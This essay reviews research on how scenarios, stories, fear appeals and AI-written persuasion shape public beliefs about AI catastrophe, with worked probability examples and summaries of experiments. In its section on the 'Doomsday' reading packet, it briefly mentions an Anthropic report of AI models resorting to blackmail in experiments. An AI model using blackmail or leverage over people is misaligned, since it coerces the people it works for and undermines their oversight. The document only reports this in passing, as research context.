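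A short calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a scenario has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. A reader who nods at every step may finish with the impression that the story will probably come true, when the odds are nearly four to one against it. The result is also very sensitive to the steps. If each has a 90% chance, the story has a 48% chance, and at 95% it has a 70% chance. Two readers who almost agree about every step can therefore disagree widely about the ending.

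Changing the wording can prevent much of the error. In another version of the heart-attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked for the percentage of men in each category, and 65% of students gave a higher figure for the smaller category. When the question asked how many of "100 participants" fell into each category, 25% did. The share fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55. A scenario writer could use this method by asking readers to imagine 100 futures and say in how many the first step happens, in how many of those the second does, and so on.

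### Many possible routes

The low probability of one story says little about the probability of its ending, because a catastrophe could happen in some other way. Suppose there are five independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. The chance of avoiding any one of them is 95%, and the chance of avoiding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is therefore

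1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. A reader who knows only one of the routes and judges it correctly will put the total risk at 5%, less than a quarter of the true figure. Even if a vivid film doubles that estimate to 10%, it will still be less than half of what it should be. So a film can lead its viewers to overrate the story it tells and underrate the danger as a whole.

Real routes are unlikely to be fully independent. If all five depended on the same failure of regulation and always happened together, the chance of at least one happening would be only 5%, compared with 25% if no two could happen together. Adding up the risks requires knowing how they are connected, and few scenarios include this information.

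Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios can make an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A story in which an AI company's safety plan works is easy to tell, but the plan may fail in dozens of ways, none of which seems likely on its own.

Listing the routes to a broad possibility and asking people to judge each one is an imperfect remedy, because it can inflate their estimates. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of political forecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised their estimates for so many outcomes that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The most flexible thinkers, who usually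 made better forecasts, were the most affected. They could see how almost anything might happen, and they raised the probability of each scenario they took seriously without lowering the others.

One explanation is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so a fuller description brings more supporting evidence to mind. The resulting error can be detected and partly corrected. For example, using invented figures, an expert gives three rival futures probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, then raises them to 45%, 50% and 40% after reading a scenario for each. The new figures add up to 135%. Dividing each by 1.35 gives about 33%, 37% and 30%, close to the original estimates, so most of the apparent learning was inflation. Members of the public who read a single alarming scenario have no rival figures to add up, so they would not notice the error.

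Unpacking can also push estimates down. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely when told the probabilities of the separate pathways to it. Each pathway is less probable than the outcome as a whole, and these smaller numbers seem to have lowered people's overall estimates. Someone who publishes a list of five AI dangers at 5% each might therefore reassure readers, although the correct total is 23% if the dangers are independent. Together with Tetlock's results, this suggests that vivid descriptions of pathways without numbers tend to raise the judged risk and small numbers tend to lower it, but neither reliably leads people to the right answer.

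### Scenario exercises for managers

Businesses use scenarios mainly to choose plans that would work in several possible futures, and less to estimate probabilities. Experiments on that use have had more encouraging results. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business decisions, asked people for ranges that they were confident would contain an uncertain quantity. People usually make such ranges too narrow, but his participants widened theirs after working with plausible scenarios. Schoemaker argued that scenarios can use one bias to counteract another, because the detail that makes a story too believable also makes overconfident people consider futures they would have dismissed.

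Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested management students in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). A full planning exercise made the students less likely to change their decision when the same facts were presented differently, and improved the quality of their decisions. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied practising experts assessing long-term investments in transport. Using several scenarios did not change the experts' average confidence, but it moved them towards investments that kept more options open.

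These results are compatible with the work on the conjunction fallacy because the participants had a different task. A transport planner who compares four futures can choose a flexible design without deciding which future is most likely. Governments could prepare for AI catastrophe similarly, for instance by choosing backup systems that would help after a cyberattack, a loss of control or an ordinary power failure. But the participants had time, several scenarios to compare and a decision to make, while most people who encounter a story about AI catastrophe see one film or read one article and have no investment to choose.

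### From small experiments to a public

Most of these studies were randomised experiments, so they can show that imagining an event, or reading a particular description of it, changed people's answers. They are much less useful for estimating how large the change would be across a country, because Carroll's samples had fewer than 100 people each and most of the participants in this research were students answering soon after a short exercise. Yudkowsky (2008), who applied the research on mental shortcuts to global catastrophes, assured sceptical readers that experimenters had already tried the obvious variations and found the results robust. That is fair for the conjunction fallacy in problems where people rely on resemblance or a causal link, though asking about numbers of people greatly reduces the fallacy. The evidence that imagining a disaster raises its perceived risk is more mixed,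 as Bø and Wolff's experiments show.

Outside the laboratory, people also see competing pictures, which could weaken the effect of imagining any one of them. Carroll's students each imagined one winner, but a voter in 1976 would have heard supporters of both candidates describe victory. Someone who watches *The Terminator* may also use a helpful chatbot every day, which makes a different future easy to imagine. Repetition could strengthen the effect. Bø and Wolff cite research in which imagining an event several times made it seem more likely, and film audiences have been watching machines revolt for decades. A single-session experiment cannot show which influence is stronger.

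It is even harder to tell whether a change in belief is an improvement. The students who overestimated "-ing" words and the analysts who rated a chain of events as more likely than one event in it had broken a rule of arithmetic or logic, so researchers could identify the error without knowing the true probability. If a film raises a viewer's estimate of the chance of human extinction from 2% to 6%, the viewer has broken no such rule. The viewer may have been swayed by special effects, or may have considered the possibility seriously for the first time.

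People may need help to consider an AI catastrophe. Kitzmann and Mistele describe Robert Kates's study, in the early 1960s, of how people managed land at risk of flooding. He found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers thought they should worry about, and that managers struggled to imagine a flood unlike any they had known. People who have experienced only minor AI incidents may likewise base their limit on those incidents. A story can describe something beyond that limit, but the managers Kates studied would still have needed a hydrologist to tell them how high to build a flood wall.

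## Experiments on stories and frightening messages

The students in the imagination experiments had to picture events for themselves. A novel or film makes this easier by supplying a scene, characters and a reason to keep reading or watching. Campaigners can also frighten people directly, without a story. Researchers have tested both approaches many times, mostly on health and climate change, but they know far more about what people say straight after a message than about what they do months later.

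### How a story absorbs its readers

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) built on the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with part of it and returns somewhat changed.

In their account, the reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the story's events. The reader may stop noticing people coming into the room and, more importantly, may lose touch with facts that contradict the story. Absorbed readers are less able to argue with the story, and less willing, because checking the facts would interrupt their enjoyment. The events begin to feel like personal experience, and readers grow attached to the characters, whose beliefs then carry more weight. Afterwards, readers may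 keep some of the beliefs the story implied.

A story can persuade partly by getting people to stop comparing its claims with what they already know, whereas a good argument persuades by encouraging that comparison. This makes stories a risky way to teach accurate beliefs. Green and Brock cite experiments by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice in which readers seemed to absorb false statements from fiction, including that mental illness is contagious.

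To measure transportation, Green and Brock asked readers how far they agreed with 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended." Most of their participants read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers held more of the beliefs that the story implied, and in one experiment they found fewer false notes in it. But people who already agreed with the story may have become absorbed in it more easily, so in their fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, Green and Brock used reading instructions to change how absorbed people became. Less absorbed readers held fewer of the story's beliefs, which suggests that absorption helps persuade readers. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint that people argue from films they know are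 fictional.

### How much stories change minds

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled dozens of studies that measured whether people moved towards a story's point of view. They reported correlations (r), which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If half the participants receive the story, a correlation converts to standard deviations by the formula

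d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so their correlation of 0.19 for attitudes is about 0.39 SD, between small and medium. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, analysed a newer set of randomised experiments on films, television, radio and podcasts. In 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one, they found effects of a similar size.

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard, r | The same in SD | Rahmani and colleagues, SD |
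|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Braddock and Dillard's high figure for behaviour comes from only five studies with 978 participants, and behaviour shows the smallest effect in the newer analysis. The setting also matters. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 SD in laboratories but 0.11 SD in field experiments, and the field estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. People at home can look at a phone or change the channel, while laboratory participants have little to do except watch.

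Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies of whether stories change how important an issue seems. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This is a serious gap in the evidence for anyone who wants to create demand for policy, because a voter can agree that AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate based on housing costs.

The figures in the table compare a story with no message, or with a message about something else. A campaigner usually has to choose between a story and a plain statement of the facts, and stories have a much smaller advantage in that comparison. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in 14 direct comparisons. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found an advantage of 0.14 SD for stories immediately after exposure, but none for beliefs. *Impact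 of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) analysed 25 health studies and found an overall effect of r = 0.063, or about 0.13 SD, with no significant effect for printed stories.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be the size of their audience. Millions of people will watch a thriller about AI, but few will read a technical report. Experiments that assign people to one or the other remove this difference, so they may underestimate how much fiction raises awareness.

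### Climate fiction

Climate change is probably the closest well-studied parallel to AI catastrophe, since it is also a large danger that experts warn about and novelists write about. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues ran the first experiment on how climate fiction affects readers, with 1,671 Americans. According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*, the participants came from two groups that Yale researchers call "Concerned" and "Cautious", so the results do not cover people who dismiss climate change or are already alarmed by it.

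Some participants read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future of severe drought. Others read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic story about denial set in the present. A comparison group read an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace. Both climate stories made readers more worried about global warming, more likely to think it would harm them personally, and more likely to rate it as important. The effects were small to medium and similar for the two stories, so fiction may not need a dystopian setting to raise concern.

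When the researchers questioned the same people a month later, they could no longer detect an effect. In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson argues that novels and repeated exposure would probably have larger and longer-lasting effects than one short story. That is plausible, and he cites research on repetition, but his own experiment did not test it. Readers of climate novels have also usually chosen them, and his survey found that these readers tended to be younger, more liberal and more worried about the climate than non-readers.

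*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) reports a British experiment in which 1,085 adults each received a summary of climate science, an unrelated story, or a climate story as text, audio or animated video. People who read the science reported more support for climate policies than those who read the climate story, but also more sadness and guilt. The video was the most effective format for raising donations to environmental charities, and its viewers felt more hopeful. The science text included practical advice on diet and energy use as well as bad news.

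### Letters from the future and stories about oneself

A printed story is the same for everyone, and readers can decide that its events would never happen to them. Two teams have used AI to tailor stories to individual readers, with different results.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested 1,654 American parents. One group read a factual report on two possible worlds in 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Another group read about the same two worlds in letters from an imaginary person living then. For a third group, the AI wrote the letters as if from the participant's own child as an adult, using the child's name, age and location.

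Parents who read letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050. But their support for climate policy, on a scale from 1 to 7, was slightly lower than that of parents who read the report, by 0.01 points for the stranger's letters and 0.05 points for the child's. Letter readers were three or four percentage points more likely to give away a 50-cent bonus, but chance could explain that difference. Whether the letters were from a stranger or the participant's own child made no detectable difference.

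The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's version and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs repeating. A moving description of a better world may have reminded parents how far away it was.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Every participant received some climate information, so it cannot show whether the letters would have worked better than no message. The analysis also included only people who had opened both futures, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If impatient people gave up on the letters more often, the remaining letter readers were probably more engaged. That would tend to make the letters look more effective than they were, yet they still showed no advantage.

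In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people help write the story. A participant fills in a form about their life, and an AI system writes the opening of an event that affects them. It then works out the likely consequences and, as the participant types, suggests short continuations that they can accept or ignore. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, those using the machine wrote for about six minutes about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same topic or used the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

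Compared with the expert's story, co-writing made both dangers feel closer, by 0.36 SD for science funding and 0.38 SD for satellites. Its effect on attitudes was much larger for satellites (0.54 SD) than for science funding (0.16 SD). Compared with unrelated writing, the gain in attitudes was 0.67 SD for satellites and 0.10 SD for science funding, though the science funding gain could be due to chance.

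Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. But the experiments differed in other ways. The researchers asked two questions about science funding and seven about satellites, including whether people would vote against a politician who cut the budget. In the science experiment, the expert's story described a girl whose cancer was cured, while the co-written stories described care that came too late. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the plot rather than from who wrote it.

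An AI-driven attack on banking or power would resemble the satellite case. In about a third of the favourable comments on that experiment, people described discovering a hidden dependence, such as on card payments, and in about a quarter they described rehearsing what they would do. This rehearsal might make people somewhat better able to act, but extinction would give participants little to rehearse. Heavy news coverage of AI may also have already settled many people's opinions.

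Detail also made some people doubt the stories. Some thought the 14-month wait was too long to be true, and one participant in the satellite experiment called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so interested in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy that had caused it.

A very large climate study offers some evidence that writing works and reading does not, but nobody has yet compared reading and writing the same story about a catastrophe. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6%.

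### Fear and efficacy

Many warnings about AI have no characters and only describe how bad things could get. The usual theory of how people respond to such messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992).

According to Witte, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether a response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who are confident enough of both, which Witte calls efficacy, try to control the danger, for example by storing water before an expected attack on the water supply. People who lack this confidence try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the warner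 is manipulating them. The model therefore predicts that a more frightening message can produce less action if it leaves people feeling helpless.

An early experiment shows that practical instructions can make people much more likely to act on a warning. In 1965, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets changed attitudes more, but didn't get more students vaccinated. About 28% of students who also received a map and a plan for visiting the health centre got the injection, compared with about 3% of those who received only the warnings. The students presumably already knew where the health centre was. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

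Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, with more than 27,000 participants, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 SD compared with less frightening messages or none. The effect was about 0.4 SD when the message told people they could do something effective, and about 0.2 SD when it did not. Fear also worked better for actions people take once, such as getting tested, than for habits. They found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, which counts against Witte's prediction that such messages backfire when audiences feel helpless.

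Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok dispute this favourable view. They argue that a proper test has to vary threat and efficacy separately and then measure what people do. To see why, suppose a campaign produces four leaflets about AI and counts how many readers write to a legislator.

| | No practical advice | Practical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning | 10% | 10% |
| Frightening warning | 10% | 25% |

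The full table is needed to see that fear and advice work only in combination. A researcher who compares only the frightening leaflet with advice and the mild one without it will find a gain of 15 percentage points, and may credit fear with all of it. Averaging over both columns gives fear an effect of 7.5 points, but its effect is 15 points with advice and zero without it.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok found only six studies of this kind for *Threatening communication* (2013). In those studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), they and two colleagues criticised the wider literature, including Tannenbaum's analysis, partly because so many studies measured attitudes and intentions instead of behaviour.

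Their objection to the outcome measures is strong, since a frightened person can easily tick a box saying they intend to act. But six studies are a weak basis for claiming that fear without efficacy never works, and most of this research concerns personal health, where the person who acts also gets the benefit. Both sides would advise campaigners to describe an effective response in any frightening message.

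In the 63-country climate study, whether fear seemed to work depended on which outcome was measured. Gloomy information chosen to arouse negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other exercise. Participants could also do a tedious number-checking task to have real trees planted. None of the 11 exercises increased this effort, and the gloomy one reduced it. Participants may have felt helpless, as Witte's model would predict, or they may have been tired or thought a few trees made little difference.

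### What one person can do about AI catastrophe

Efficacy depends on the kind of catastrophe. Most households can stock the basic supplies that would help in a cyberattack on power and payments, so a frightening message about such an attack could meet both of Witte's conditions.

Extinction is harder, because prevention mostly requires people to act together. Almost anyone can write to a legislator, but few will believe that their own letter would make a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 letters raise a bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and that the bill would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If each letter contributes equally, one letter reduces the risk by

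0.10 / 50,000 × 0.01 = 0.00000002

or one in 50 million. With eight billion people alive, that is still an average of 160 lives saved per letter. The letter may be well worth writing, yet its author will never see any effect from it. These figures also assume that the bill works, which experts on AI might dispute.

A campaigner can describe what a group has achieved instead of what one member can do. This is easier for fundraisers at established charities. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI model explained to people how donations to Save the Children produce measurable results. People who talked to it gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had an unrelated chat. Organisations working against extinction cannot measure how many extinctions they have prevented, but they can honestly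 report intermediate results, such as a law passed or a dangerous flaw found, and leave donors to judge how much these matter.

Novels often leave readers to work out an effective response. For *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (2018), Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 people who had read climate novels, and concluded that heightened awareness is only as valuable as the ideas about effective action already in circulation. He also found that many readers came to associate climate change with intensely negative emotions. Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* moved one teacher in Texas to reconsider her priorities, and her household began using recyclable shopping bags. The survey had no comparison group, but her example fits Witte's model reasonably well. She wanted to act and chose something she knew how to do, though it would have almost no effect on the climate.

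### How quickly the effects fade

The climate stories lost their detectable effect within a month, but the effects of other messages have lasted longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an AI model argue with British adults about political issues. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in attitudes remained.

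In the later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about their attitudes again after a median of ten months. Conversations with AI had initially shifted participants' attitudes by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but only 1.9 points of that shift remained. Conversations with human persuaders had shifted attitudes by 7.3 points, and the remaining 0.4 points could have been due to chance. The extra giving to Save the Children had also disappeared when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

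Attitudes do not seem to fade at a constant rate. If 39% of an effect survived each month, the share left after ten months would be

0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008

or less than one hundredth of one percent. About 15% of the AI's effect remained, so most of the loss probably comes early and a small part persists. This is only a rough comparison, because the two figures come from different experiments with different AI models.

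When studies measured the same audience twice, the effect of a story nearly always declined. Rahmani and colleagues report an average effect of 0.27 SD immediately after exposure and 0.20 SD in measurements taken more than a day later, a difference that chance could explain. Comparing these averages may make the effect look more lasting than it is, because they come from partly different studies. Researchers who decide to wait six months may also choose a longer or better drama.

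Oschatz and Marker found that stories had about the same advantage over factual messages at first (0.14 SD) as they did later (0.16 SD). The persuasion itself may still have faded. For example, if a story's effect fell from 0.40 SD to 0.25 SD while a leaflet's fell from 0.26 SD to 0.09 SD, the story's advantage would grow slightly. Transportation, or absorption in the story, helped to explain the immediate advantage but not the later one, so how absorbed an audience is at the time is a poor guide to what it will believe months later.

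It matters less that a message's effect fades if people do something lasting while they are still persuaded. Water stored after an alarming programme is still there when the alarm wears off, and a law stays in force after the public loses interest. A campaign that has to keep people worried for ten years would need to repeat its message many times, which might tire them.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

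In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether the messages that change attitudes most are the ones that get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

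The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers then compared different versions of the conversation, using 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. Versions that changed attitudes more were hardly more likely to produce signatures, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 between the two effects.

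These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because each is based on so few versions. The approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong link between changing minds and prompting action is still possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any link harder to find.

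The AI was most effective at changing attitudes when it concentrated on facts about the issue, but this strategy was the least effective at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies increased signatures by 23.7 points, and helping people plan when and how they would act increased them by 21.2. The plan that came with the tetanus booklet had worked in a similar way.

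None of this contradicts the finding that stories change both attitudes and behaviour on average, since one message can affect both while another affects one more and the other less. A campaigner who tests ten scripts about AI and picks the one that most increases agreement may therefore miss the one that would produce the most letters to legislators. The participants were also being paid to take the survey, and signing a petition takes only a minute or two, much less effort than storing supplies for a blackout or campaigning for years.

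Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. When a measure is that popular, a campaigner may achieve more by giving supporters a specific task than by trying to convince the rest.

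## Tests of messages about AI catastrophe

Only a handful of studies have directly tested messages about AI catastrophe. Most measured what people believed or worried about within minutes of reading or listening. Few recorded whether people took any action, and none measured their capacity to act. Campaigners have still drawn practical conclusions from these studies, especially about whether to mention extinction or talk about jobs and children instead.

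### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If the critics are right, a campaign about extinction could weaken support for rules against those harms.

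*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, conducted between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, or to read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

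The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, these are small effects of a little over 0.2 SD. In February, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest a distraction effect. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if headlines had no effect, three or four of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the threshold. In June they ran a better experiment, with more participants, and asked each of them about every type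 of outcome. The difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance, though a small distraction effect is still possible.

Participants considered existential outcomes less likely than present harms, but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. Human extinction would surely be worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps few participants had really pictured extinction, as Anders would have predicted, or perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference.

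These answers measure awareness and belief, but not whether the beliefs were accurate. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition. Those results would be evidence of demand, but the main text of their article does not report them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens in institutions. A reader can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have fixed budgets, so their attention to one danger could still reduce their attention to the other.

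### Three alarming articles in one sitting

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that describing AI in human terms made little difference to people's opinions of it. To check that opinions could change at all in one session, they also gave 97 Americans with no background in computer science a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It contained extracts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a report by Anthropic on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

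Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after the packet. Other participants, chosen at random, read neutral articles about language models. The difference between the two groups' changes is a better measure of the alarming articles' effect than the first group's change alone.

| Agreement on a five-point scale | Change, Doomsday packet | Change, neutral articles | Difference |
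|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on society | −0.40 | +0.13 | −0.53 |
| Safety testing can prevent problems | −0.32 | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 | +0.21 |

On the last question, the Doomsday packet probably made readers more worried about losing control of AI. Agreement that this was a risk fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers. It fell because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, and the later ones were harder to agree with. Beforehand, for example, they asked whether people might rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether humans might be unable to turn it off. This estimate of the packet's effect is rough, because Hou and colleagues report only the before-and-after comparison for the Doomsday readers, which they judged inconclusive on this question.

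The packet did not change people's overall expectations about AI replacing human workers, so alarm about catastrophe did not spread to jobs.

The loss of faith in safety testing could be a problem for campaigners. Many proposed AI laws require companies to test their systems, and people who doubt such tests may see little point in demanding them. In Witte's terms, the packet raised perceived threat and lowered perceived efficacy. Hou and colleagues did not ask about any policy, so nobody knows whether these readers wanted stricter laws or had given up on them.

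The participants were also unusually attentive. They earned $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Someone who skims the same articles on a phone would probably change their mind less.

### Arguments and counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes surveys in which about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated again. In the main survey of 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven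 would occur about six times in 100, so even the direction of the effect is a little uncertain.

In an earlier round with 40 people, the researchers had listed objections beneath each argument. Twenty-one participants lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 attempts. The sample was small, and the researchers did not randomly assign who saw objections. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to rely on arguments alone, because readers will see the objections on the news even if a campaigner leaves them out of a leaflet.

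The researchers also included a dummy argument, claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Some people were evidently answering carelessly or politely, so campaigners may learn very little by asking an audience whether a message was convincing.

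An appeal to expert opinion raised participants' estimates least, possibly because it gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Most participants had started with a higher figure, so some may have lowered theirs to match. The most effective arguments described ordinary human activity getting out of control, rather than machines as a rival species.

AI Impacts called its surveys small and scrappy. Respondents gave lower probabilities when they chose from ranges that included "under 1%" than when they typed a number. The beliefs the surveys measured can't be very settled if they depend so much on how people enter their answers.

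### One victim or many

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia for their paper *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Each person read a short story about facial-recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about many victims.

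Concern rose after every story, but every participant read one, so the study can't separate the effect of the stories from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Ward and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read either a story about a single victim or one that used statistics. The single-victim stories raised concern by 0.06 points more, a difference so small that the researchers needed a large sample to detect it. Participants also found these stories more vivid, and this statistically accounted for most of the difference. But the study did not vary vividness on its own, so something else that makes a story vivid, such as sympathy for the character, could be responsible.

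The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. So an imagined event can be as compelling as stories taken from the news, at least when it resembles something that has already happened to people. The study measured concern, which is a sign of awareness, but readers can't learn how likely such an attack is from a story about one invented victim.

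### Asking the same people before and after

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, ran some of the earliest tests of media coverage. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes how participants answered questions, saw a media item and answered again. The researchers counted an item as effective if a participant then ranked AI higher among possible causes of human extinction, or mentioned it for the first time. They also asked participants to estimate the probability of extinction.

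Counting only the people who move in the desired direction makes almost any message look successful. In the AI Impacts survey, this method would have given a success rate of 20%, although nearly as many people moved the other way. Someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction is very likely to mention AI when asked about extinction. The answer is evidence of awareness, but it may only show that the person was paying attention. The tests date from the first months after ChatGPT made AI a common topic, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

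A more recent survey was conducted at a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) matched these people's answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

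The average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares reported the midpoint, so the median jumps by 20 points when the middle person moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

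| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew least tended to give higher estimates. They may have been catching up with arguments that others had already taken into account. But they ended up further from the self-described experts than they had started, and became more confident, so it is hard to say that their beliefs became more accurate.

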